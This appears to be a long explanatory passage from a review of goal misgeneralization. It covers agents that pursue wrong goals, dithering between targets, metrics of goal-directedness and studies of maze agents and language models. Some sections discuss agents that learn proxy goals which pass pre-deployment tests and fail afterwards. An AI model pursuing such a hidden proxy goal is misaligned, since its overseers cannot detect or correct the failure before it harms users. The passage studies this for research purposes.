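PlaNet, an agent from 2018, works this way, with a third model that estimates the current state from the agent's observations so far. At each step, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences. It uses the transition model to predict where each sequence would lead and the reward model to estimate its total reward. It then uses these estimates to refine its plan.

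When both models are wrong, the agent pursues the wrong goal and fails to reach it. Improving only the transition model then makes the outcome worse if those failures had sometimes produced something useful or kept the agent away from something harmful.

Suppose a cart with this kind of planner has to take ten crates of fish to a cold store, and the return is the number of crates that reach it. In training, the loading bay was inside the cold store. At a new harbour, the loading bay is next to the cold store, but the reward model still gives the loading bay the highest score. The ground there is also wet, and the transition model, which was trained on dry concrete, incorrectly predicts how far the cart will slide.

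| | Reward model not repaired | Reward model repaired |
|---|---|---|
| **Transition model not repaired** | 2 | 3 |
| **Transition model repaired** | 1 | 10 |

With neither model repaired, the cart aims for the loading bay but slides, and two of the ten crates end up in the cold store by luck. With only the transition model repaired, it reaches the loading bay more reliably, and only one crate ends up in the cold store. With only the reward model repaired, it aims for the cold store but usually slides past, and three crates get there. With both repaired, all ten crates reach the cold store.

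How much of the loss is attributed to the wrong goal and how much to the lack of skill depends on which the developers repair first. The two repairs together raise the return by 8 crates, from 2 to 10. If the developers repair the goal first, the return rises from 2 to 3, and the capability repair then raises it to 10, so the goal is credited with 1 crate and capability with 7. If they repair capability first, the return falls from 2 to 1, and the goal repair then raises it to 10, so capability is credited with minus 1 and the goal with 9.

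Nothing about the cart favours making one repair before the other, so there is no unique way to divide the failure between goal and capability. Repairing only the goal changes the return by +1, and repairing only the capability changes it by −1. These changes cancel out, so the whole gain of 8 comes from having both repairs at once. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value, which assigns 5 to the goal and 3 to capability, but this is a convention for dividing credit, since no single repair in the example raises the return by either amount.

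Some failures can be divided between capability and the goal in a way that doesn't depend on the order of repair. If the four returns had been 2 with nothing repaired, 4 with capability repaired, 5 with the goal repaired and 7 with both, repairing capability would add 2 and repairing the goal would add 3, whichever came first. A tester can tell whether a failure divides this way only by measuring all four combinations. Developers who tried one repair at a time on the cart would see the capability repair make things worse and the goal repair barely help, and might abandon both.

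All of this assumes that a developer can repair one part without changing the other. This is possible in principle with a planner like PlaNet. A policy made of a single network might also plan internally, but Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much existing networks do so. Extra training on such a network may change both its skills and its target, and then nobody can fill in the four cells separately.

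### Does a wrong goal bring incompetence with it?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argues that goal misgeneralization and capability failure are distinct in the abstract, but that in real settings "the wrong goal may often lead to capability failure". For example, a system that learned from its training images that tumours with a ruler beside them are malignant cannot competently predict malignancy in more varied images. Hadshar also notes that the two failures are often hard to tell apart. Victoria Krakovna, who worked with Shah on the definition of goal misgeneralization, made the same point in an interview for the review.

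In the tumour example, the low score on malignancy is not in itself evidence of lost skill, because any system that pursues the wrong goal does badly at the intended one by definition. To find out whether the system lost skill, a tester would have to check whether it still detects rulers in the new images, and whether a little extra training on varied images would teach it to recognise malignant tumours. If it needed extensive retraining, it had probably never learned to recognise them, because looking for rulers was enough in training. Learning the wrong goal would then have prevented it from learning the skill that the intended goal requires.

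Hadshar's claim therefore seems most plausible when the wrong goal is easier than the intended one and requires different skills, and less plausible when the two goals share most of their skills. The coin agent had to get past the same obstacles whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level, and it kept that ability. The key collector normally still opened chests after collecting the keys.

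A theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also shows that a policy can pursue the wrong goal without losing any skill. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing a proxy goal can lead to substantially worse results on the intended goal. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a policy counts as well trained if its training score is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, some well-trained policy pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and does badly at the intended goal. The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy, so Hadshar could still be right about what usually happens.

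Hadshar concludes that if badly wrong goals come with incompetence, developers are unlikely to deploy the systems that have them. But this depends on the incompetence showing up before deployment. If developers tested the tumour classifier on images from the same source as its training data, the rulers it relied on would still be there and it would score well. The incompetence would appear only when they tested it on images from somewhere else, or when doctors started using it.

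## Indecision, dithering and oscillation between competing targets

An agent can keep every skill a task needs and still achieve nothing because two targets attract it at once. It may freeze, staying where it is although it could reach either target. It may dither, switching between the targets so often that it reaches neither. Or it may oscillate, settling into a regular cycle, such as walking almost all the way to one target, then almost all the way to the other, and back again.

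Some decisive behaviour can look like indecision. In a settled compromise, a single course of action partly serves both targets. *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) gives the example of an animal with a hazard nearby and food to the west. Running south would take it directly away from the hazard, but running west takes it away from the hazard and towards the food. An agent may also pick one target per episode and go straight to it. Over a hundred episodes it might visit one target 60 times and the other 40 times, and these totals can look like wavering even though the agent never hesitated. A tester therefore has to look at the path within each episode as well as where it ended.

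### A walker between two targets

Suppose an agent stands on a line of positions numbered 0 to 10, with a target at each end, and decides afresh at every step whether to go left or right. Each target has a pull, a number for how strongly it attracts the agent. If D is the pull of the right-hand target minus the pull of the left-hand one, the agent moves right with probability

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × D))

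At position 5 the pulls are equal, so the first step is equally likely to go either way. Later steps depend on how the pull changes with distance.

Suppose a target's pull grows as the agent approaches, and equals 10 minus the distance. After a step from 5 to 6, the right-hand target pulls with 6 and the left-hand one with 4, so D is 2 and the chance of continuing right is 0.73. At position 7 it is 0.88. The agent therefore usually commits to the side it first stepped towards, and it reaches an end in 6.3 steps on average, compared with a minimum of 5.

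Suppose each target's pull equals its distance from the agent, so that it grows as an unmet need does when an animal moves away from what it needs. At position 6, the right-hand target now pulls with 4 and the left-hand one with 6, so the agent continues right with probability 0.27 and otherwise turns back. It spends about 83% of its time on positions 4, 5 and 6, and takes about 64,000 steps on average to reach either end.

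Dorer's *Behavior Networks for Continuous Domains using Situation-Dependent Motivations*, a paper on simulated football players, separates maintenance goals from achievement goals. A player's motivation to pursue a maintenance goal, such as having stamina, should rise as the goal becomes less satisfied. Its motivation to pursue an achievement goal, such as scoring, should rise as it gets closer to achieving it. Two achievement goals at opposite ends of a field would make a player commit to one, while two maintenance goals would make it hover between them.

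The disturbance test described earlier can suggest the wrong target for the hovering agent. Someone who pushed the agent to position 8 would see it return to the middle, and could reasonably conclude that the middle was its target. Removing one of the two targets is a better test. Without the left-hand target, the agent's chance of moving right from position 5 is 0.92 and it soon reaches the right-hand target, whereas an agent seeking the middle would stay there. Whether hovering counts as a compromise depends on what the middle does for either need, since a guard posted between two gates may be doing a good job, while an animal halfway between food and water gets neither.

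### How much persistence is enough

One way to stop dithering is to add a fixed bonus to the pull in whichever direction the agent last moved. The table shows results for an agent that starts in the middle and whose pulls grow with distance.

| Bonus | Chance of going on at position 6 | Chance of reaching an end without turning | Average steps to reach an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 1 in 37,000 | about 64,000 |
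| 4 | 0.73 | 1 in 85 | about 360 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 19 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 6.5 |

The backward pull rises from 2 at position 6 to 8 at position 9, so the agent is more likely to go on than to turn back at every step only if the bonus is above 8. With a bonus of 4, the agent looks as committed at position 6 as the agent with pulls that grow with nearness, but it still takes about 360 steps because the backward pull keeps growing past position 6.

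The size of bonus that works also depends on the length of the line. On a line from 0 to 20, the pull back reaches 18 just before the end. An agent with a bonus of 12 reached an end of the short line without turning 82% of the time, but would do so on the long one about once in 2,200 attempts. An agent could therefore learn enough persistence for its training mazes and start dithering in larger ones, without having lost any skill.

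An agent with memory can use a simpler fix, which is to store its current target and switch only when the other target's pull is greater by some margin. With a margin of 8 or more, it goes from the middle of the short line to an end in five steps. If the margin is too small, the agent oscillates regularly instead of hovering. With a margin of 6, for example, it walks back and forth between positions 1 and 9 forever.

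*The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) describes a similar device, called a latch, for agents with drives such as hunger. A latch has two thresholds and one bit of memory. Hunger starts to influence the agent's behaviour when it rises above the upper threshold and stops when it falls below the lower one. Between the thresholds, the bit records whether the agent is already acting on its hunger. Without a latch, Bryson writes, an agent dithers, eating just enough to make drinking seem more important, then drinking just enough to make eating seem more important. Simulated monkeys with latches alternated smoothly between grooming one another and exploring alone.

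### Action selection in animals and robots

Biologists and roboticists studied this problem as "action selection" long before anyone wrote about goal misgeneralization. Tyrrell defines action selection as choosing the most appropriate action from a repertoire at each moment. His thesis follows McFarland and Sibly in assuming that different actions make incompatible demands on an animal's motor system, so the animal can perform only one at a time. A zebra that needs both food and water has to choose which to seek, and it may also need to stand still because it has seen a predator.

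Tyrrell lists persistence among the requirements for any good mechanism because an animal needs time to get into position to serve a different need. An animal at a water hole should keep drinking for a while after thirst stops being its most serious deficit. But the mechanism must also allow interruptions, since an animal that keeps grazing when a predator appears is too persistent.

Tyrrell tested several mechanisms on a simulated animal that had to feed, drink, avoid predators and meet other needs, and scored them by the animal's genetic fitness. In the simplest mechanism, each need had a drive, and the strongest drive determined what the animal did. In Tyrrell's first version, the drives depended only on the animal's deficits and not on what was available nearby, and the animal dithered. It stopped dithering in a later version, in which nearby food strengthened the drive to eat. In the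 line model, this change amounts to adding a pull that grows with nearness to one that grows with need. If a target's pull is its distance plus w times its nearness, the walker commits when w is greater than 1 and hovers when it is less.

The final drive mechanism averaged 6.23 over 6,600 runs. The best mechanism, Tyrrell's extension of a design by Rosenblatt and Payton, averaged 8.31. It combines the preferences of all the needs before choosing an action, using a more elaborate rule than a simple sum, so it can find compromises. Persistence evidently wasn't decisive, because Tyrrell was unsure whether this best-scoring mechanism had enough of it. Another mechanism, based on the biologist Konrad Lorenz's picture of motives filling up like reservoirs, tended to stick to one kind of behaviour for some time, and it averaged only 2.71.

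A network by Pattie Maes came last, with an average of 0.25. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) had described an agent as a collection of modules that activate and inhibit one another, with no central decision-maker. Tyrrell found that the network was poor at persisting, partly because it reset a module's activation to zero as soon as the module had acted, so an agent that had just begun an activity was less inclined to continue it. However, he attributed most of the low score to other design faults, and he acknowledged that Maes had specified her mechanism more precisely than others had specified theirs, which left him less room to interpret it favourably.

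Dorer's football experiment gives a cleaner comparison of how often agents switch, because its two teams had the same perceptions and behaviours and differed only in how they chose between behaviours. The team using Maes's mechanism switched behaviour 1,105 times, and the team using Dorer's switched 546 times. Dorer attributes the difference to the resetting and to a feature of the new mechanism that helps a chosen behaviour keep its lead. The new mechanism also has an inertia setting, which carries over a fraction of each behaviour's previous activation. The team that switched less scored more goals, averaging 7.8 against 6.3 over 30 games, but the difference was not significant at Dorer's threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.03). Some switching is useful in football, so halving the number of switches doesn't show that half of them were dithering.

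*Executive Attention and Action Selection in a Neurally Controlled Simulated Robot* lists excessively frequent changes of behaviour among the faults that many robots show in unfamiliar circumstances. These changes can look like distraction or indecision, and the robot finishes its task late or never. The list also includes inappropriate persistence, where the robot continues a behaviour that isn't working. Designers who use a large bonus to stop dithering risk causing this persistence instead.

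Mice appear to solve the problem with something like a latch. *Dynamics of Mode-Switching in Neural Networks* describes recordings from neurons across a mouse's brain while the animal balanced its needs. It also describes a recurrent network (one with memory) trained to reproduce the main features of those recordings. The trained network had two basins of attraction, groups of states that it tends to fall into and stay in, one for seeking food and the other for seeking water. A line of semi-stable states joined the basins, and a network that settled on that line would be undecided.

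### Deciding within a time limit

Adding persistence makes long indecision rare, but Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no mechanism can rule it out. His example is the old puzzle, named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, of an ass that starves between two equal bales of hay. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, the ass starts at a position x from 0 to 1, and A(x) is its position after a fixed time t. An ass that starts at either bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that A is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the starting position makes only a tiny change in the later one. A must then take every value between 0 and 1, so for some range of starting positions the ass has reached neither bale at time t. This is true for every t, including times long enough for the ass to starve.

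No decision-maker can be guaranteed to make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. Lamport gives the example of a driver at a railway crossing without a barrier, who has to cross or wait before the train arrives. In a narrow range of arrival times, the driver starts across, hesitates and perhaps switches several times between brake and accelerator, which is dithering in the sense used here.

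Lamport rejects the two solutions people usually suggest. The first is a rule that the driver stops whenever undecided, but the driver then has to decide whether they are undecided, and the same argument applies to that decision. The second is to let random vibration tip the balance, as it tips a ball off a knife edge. Randomness does prevent anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but if the ass starts in a random place, a vibration is as likely to push it into the undecided range as out of it.

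Extra time does help. Computer engineers met the problem in arbiters, circuits that decide whether a signal has arrived yet. In a well-designed arbiter, the chance of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. The committed walker on the line behaves similarly. About 5% of its walks are unfinished after 9 steps and about 0.3% after 15, and the share never reaches zero.

Lamport's argument applies most directly to physical systems that read continuous quantities. A simulated maze agent picks one of a few moves from a digital picture, and its program can easily do so at every step. The agent can still go many steps without committing to a target, and a tester who ends the episode after a fixed number of steps imposes a time limit on that choice. Lamport's principle also concerns a narrow range of starting positions. Real asses don't starve, he explains, because the range is too small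 for anyone to hit. The hovering walker fails from every starting position near the middle, so a tester who often sees an agent dither should suspect that the cause is how its pulls change with distance rather than an unlucky tie.

### Trained agents with two targets

Several trained maze agents respond to more than one target, which makes them a good place to look for dithering. The yellow-line agent that Langosco and colleagues trained usually chose the yellow gem over the red line, and they do not describe it going back and forth between the two. They mention that it occasionally got stuck in a corner. It could have been freezing or it could have lost its way, and the two look the same from outside.

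Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment produced agents whose response was divided between a piece of cheese and its usual location. A mouse-shaped agent earned reward for reaching the cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region in that corner, and widened the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

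In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They ran it once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside that region and the agent had to choose at some square between a path to the cheese and a path to the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

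The agent's choice was partly predictable from the maze. A statistical model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The model used the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of the distance from the cheese to the square where the paths divide, one in a straight line and one in steps. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese mattered even after controlling for the number of steps, and Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it.

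This kind of pull grows as the agent nears the target, as in the line model's committed case, which may be why the agent could finish its journeys without any memory of what it was doing. The mazes also have no loops, so an agent that has taken the branch to the cheese gets visibly closer with most of its steps. The remaining 18% or so of predictions, which were wrong, are harder to interpret. They could reflect chance or features of the maze that the model left out, and one run per maze is too few to tell whether the agent would choose the same way again.

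Changing activity inside the network gave more direct evidence of two separate pulls. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer, whose activity followed the cheese's position. Replacing this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's most likely move at the dividing square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Setting one of 32,768 values to a high number often drew the agent to the matching part of the maze, although the edit sometimes failed to do so, just as the agent sometimes didn't go to the real cheese.

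Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. When they did a similar calculation for the corner, adding the difference drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. To their surprise, applying both changes at once produced both effects. If a single internal variable had set the balance between cheese and corner, both adding and subtracting should have worked in each case.

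In certain mazes the agent went to neither target. In one illustrated maze, it started along the path to the top right but settled towards the bottom right. These runs are the closest thing to freezing in the study, but a third learned habit or a wrong turn would also explain them. Adding the corner difference took the agent all the way to the top right in the illustrated maze, so it had the skill to get there.

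Two parts of one system can also have different targets without visible indecision. In the coin game, the critic gave the highest value to positions beside the permeable end wall, while the actor, the part of the network that chooses the moves, ran through that wall every time. An actor with the critic's target would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues also found that a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels.

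The critic's estimates guide the actor only during training, so in the test the actor alone chose the moves and the agent didn't dither. An agent that used both when it acted, for example by letting the actor propose moves and the critic pick among them, could step through the wall and then be drawn back. Researchers who find two targets inside a network therefore still need to check which parts of it affect the next action before concluding that it will dither.

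### Reversals by language-model agents

Language-model agents sometimes undo their own steps, but most reports give too little detail to distinguish dithering from other faults. Arghal and colleagues observed agents retracing their steps when they could see only part of a grid. Attributing this to two competing targets would be an inference, and in a grid with one goal, a poor map or a forgotten route is a more likely explanation. The same study included a useless key that also attracted the model, but this did not cause dithering, since the model still nearly always reached the goal.

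Some web agents repeated one action many times when they could not operate a page. This isn't dithering either, because the agent has one target and keeps failing to reach it. Repeating the same text word for word and gradually leaving an assigned task are also separate faults.

A tester can call a language-model agent's reversals dithering only if the log shows the agent making progress towards one identifiable target, giving it up for another, and doing this more than once. For example, a coding agent might move a function into a new file, move it back, and then move it out again. It could be switching between making the program tidier and keeping the change small. But the log would look the same if a test had failed after each move, or if the earlier steps had dropped out of the text that the model can see.

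The tester can tell these causes apart by removing one target at a time. If the agent stops reversing when the instructions no longer ask for a small change, the conflict between the two requests probably caused the reversals. If it stops only when a note in its input records which option it chose, it probably lacked the kind of memory a latch provides. Most agents of this kind already have their recent steps in their input, so they can stick to a choice as long as the record of it stays there.

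## Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

A yes-or-no question about whether an agent has a goal does not suit the maze agent that usually went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The agents-and-devices test gives a probability instead, but that only measures how sure an observer can be of the answer. For mixed failures, it is more useful to ask how strongly the behaviour is organised around a target, which researchers call goal-directedness. They have proposed several measures of it, which can give the same agent very different scores.

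### How much of its ability an agent uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare what an agent achieves with what it would achieve if it made full use of its own abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

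Each R is an average return, or total reward per attempt. R_random is the return from choosing actions at random, and R_full is the best return possible at the agent's level of ability. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and 1 means it uses its abilities fully. A score above 1 means the testers underestimated those abilities.

For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 9 and 10 cm high. It does not know the heights, but it can take as many noisy measurements as it likes. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 16 cm on average. Tests of the agent's measuring suggest that, if it measured carefully, it would find the best pair (19 cm) three times in four and otherwise stack the 10 and the 7, for an average of 18.5 cm. In the real task it measures each block once and finds the best pair only one time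 in four, for an average of 17.5 cm. It beats random choice by 1.5 cm when it could have beaten it by 2.5 cm, so its score is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. A second agent that could not average more than 17.5 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues ran tasks like this in a simulated world of three to five blocks, with 30 runs per setting. To estimate R_full, they tested each model on the separate steps, such as measuring one block, and simulated an agent that made errors of the same size but otherwise chose as well as it could. They used four tasks:

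- Information Gathering: build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements.
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, say how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and Execute: build those two towers, while the environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones and sometimes inserts irrelevant text.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

The evaluation covered eight models in March and April 2025, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the difference was within the margin of error. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came close. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored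 lower on Plan and Execute. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and built a suboptimal tower anyway. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but they were still far below what full use of its abilities would have produced.

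A low score could also mean that a model is bad at combining skills, which is itself a skill. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although they needed a prompt to consider more than their first arrangement. They also took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length was probably not the main cause of the low scores.

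The score covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring because its training rewarded short answers would get a low score, even though it may be pursuing that other goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues also left out runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Such runs occurred only occasionally, mostly with the smaller models, but excluding them would remove the cases in which an agent wavered or repeated itself until it reached the limit.

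### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps an observer predict it. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here is the randomness of a policy's choices. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and the outcome that might matter to the system. In their simplest example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, the decision is which way the mouse goes, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese.
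2. Propose a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Here it is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For every level of success, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its level of success.
4. Find which of these policies best predicts what the mouse does.
5. Subtract how well a uniform random guess would predict it.

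When there is only one decision, the policies in step 3 have the form

P(d) = exp(β · U(d)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′)), summed over all available actions d′

where U(d) is the expected utility of action d. The number β measures how reliably the policy picks the better action, from 0 (at random) to infinity (always). Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction uses β = ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for a uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts it equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a policy a negative score, but they leave the measure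 unsigned.

They tried the measure on a 4 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top row. The agent moved at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise took the best action. The table gives the MEG for the grid's built-in reward and for the most predictive reward function a small neural network could find.

| Share of random actions (ε) | MEG, known reward | MEG, best reward found |
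|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Scores can exceed 0.69 because MEG adds up over all of an agent's decisions. The known-reward score falls from 2.4 to almost zero, with a tiny rise at the end that may only reflect where the numerical search stopped.

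In a second experiment, an agent that always took the best action scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square. If the two experiments used the same grid, making 10% of moves random removed most of the score. The kind of mistake probably matters, because MEG's model of a goal-seeker makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while the 10%-random agent was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else. The agents-and-devices test assumes this kind of lapse, so it would probably recognise the 10%-random agent as an agent much more easily.

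The second experiment also made the goal easier by widening it to two, three and four squares. The score for the known reward fell to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 respectively, because more policies do well at an easy goal, which makes success weaker evidence of steering. The score for the best reward found stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a reward for those squares alone predicted its behavior well.

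MEG depends on which outcomes the tester chooses to measure. If the tester measures only the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. If the tester overlooks the outcome that the system steers towards, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also applies only to the situations in which the tester ran the system. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places.

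### Looking inside the agent

The study of GPT-OSS-20B on grids by Arghal and colleagues combines behavioural scores with evidence from inside the network. They generated 300 grids and ran the model ten times on each. The share of its moves that were optimal fell roughly linearly with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. Beyond that the estimates became noisier, and the variability of its behaviour grew with distance. Once they controlled for grid size and the amount of wall, distance made a significant difference only on the larger grids. (Distance from the training data is a separate matter.)

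The probes mentioned earlier help explain the falling score. The better type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares. Even on the largest grids, its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it recovered the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

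That figure may be too high, because a wrong move can match a recovered map by luck. Across all moves, the model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87% optimal) than the recovered map (82.5%), so the probe probably introduced some of the map's errors. The experiments also don't establish that the model uses this map. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity at a single layer with activity from a grid where the model or goal was elsewhere, the chosen move did not change in any of 456 trials. Replacing it at all layers at once always changed the move.

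Another type of probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. The best version predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model reasoned about its choice and 66% of the time afterward. Predictions of all of the first five moves were more accurate before the reasoning, at 7.3%, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to hold a rough plan, which the reasoning narrows to the next step.

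### Training a classifier to recognise goals

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes training a classifier to distinguish two sets of policies. The first set is generated at random, and the second contains near-optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards. A policy's goal-directedness is how many times more likely it is to come from the second set than the first. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of belonging to the second, the score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states provide, because a policy has to look further ahead to earn them.

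In small artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was how often a policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often and could reach more states. Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one copy on the errors in a single random token (a word or part of a word) of each maths example, as a stand-in for sparse reward, and another on the errors in every token. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training on a second set of maths problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. This is evidence that training leaves a recognisable trace, but Xu and Rivera did not show that the copy trained on one token pursued anything more persistently.

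Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that a classifier can find goals inside a network, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against the methods of Xu and Rivera or Arghal and colleagues, because the networks only sorted data points into classes and the classifier used their weights instead of their activity.

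Their broader objection is that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and each goal could give a different score. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept that the score depends on the observer's choices, and describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides. Scores can still be compared if the tester keeps the goal and the setting fixed, but a score means little without them.

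### Hard cases

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, there is no cheese in the maze. Every walk then does equally well, so a random walk is optimal. MEG is 0 for every policy. Everitt and colleagues' score is undefined because R_full equals R_random, so the formula divides by zero.

A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one has the highest possible GD, 1, because it fully uses its only abilities. If only one of its two actions is right each time, its MEG is 0.69 per decision, the same as for the mouse that always finds the cheese. Both measures compare behaviour with random choice rather than with a habit, so they cannot distinguish a simple rule that serves a goal from a system that would find another way to warm the room if the heater broke.

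The MEG score of an agent with a weak but steady goal depends mostly on how long the tester watches. Suppose the agent moves along a line, stepping towards its target 55% of the time and away from it 45% of the time. If the utility is progress towards the target, MEG is only 0.005 per step, but it reaches 5.0 after 1,000 steps, more than a perfect agent gets in seven steps. Dividing by the number of steps removes this effect but makes the goal look negligible, even though the agent advances 100 squares on average over the 1,000 steps.

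GD has a similar problem. Suppose the target is 50 squares away, the return is 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise, and the agent can walk straight there. With 1,000 steps allowed, the agent arrives about 97% of the time and a random walker about 11%, so GD is about 0.96. With 100 steps allowed, GD is close to 0.

Suppose two agents each have five steps on the same line from 0 to 10, with a target at each end. One has two strong goals. It picks an end at random and walks straight to it. The other is the walker from the previous section, which hovers around the middle.

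| Agent | Outcome the tester counts | GD | MEG (maximum 3.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks an end and walks to it | Reaching the right-hand end | 0.48 | 1.06 |
| Picks an end and walks to it | Reaching either end | 1 | 2.77 |
| Hovers around the middle | Reaching either end | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The first agent looks only partly goal-directed if the tester knows about just one of its goals. The hovering agent scores close to zero even when the tester knows about both goals, and the little MEG it has comes from avoiding the ends. Its MEG would be much higher under a utility function that rewarded staying in the middle, although the middle is not its target.

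## Behaviour that fades to a default far from the training data

A goal-directedness score from one set of situations does not show how a system's pursuit of its target changes as situations become steadily less like training. As the delivery robot goes from dry pavements to damp ones, then slush, then deep snow, it could set off for the right address a little less often at each stage. Or it could set off just as often up to some point, then suddenly switch to another target or a fixed habit. Both patterns are separate from decline over time within one task, which can happen even if the robot's surroundings stay the same.

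Averaging across systems can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose ten robots each abandon the address abruptly, one at each of ten depths of snow. Their average falls in even steps as the snow deepens.

The best evidence about steadily growing shifts comes from networks that make one prediction at a time, and it supports two different accounts.

### Predictions that revert to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become more unfamiliar, a network's predictions often move towards one constant answer. This answer is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the best answer a network could give if it had to ignore its input:

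f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ), summed over all N training examples

Here yᵢ is the correct answer for example i, and L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a network that outputs class probabilities, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 0.1 each for ten equally common classes. For a network that predicts a number and is trained with squared-error loss, f* is the average of the training answers.

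The explanation depends on how a layer of a network works. A layer takes a list of numbers φ from the layer before it and computes σ(Wφ + b). W is a table of learned weights, b is a list of learned constants called biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kang and colleagues propose this sequence:

1. In training, the weights and the signals φ come to occupy the same few directions, so Wφ is large for familiar inputs.
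2. An unfamiliar input produces a φ that points partly in other directions. The weights respond little to those directions, so Wφ shrinks.
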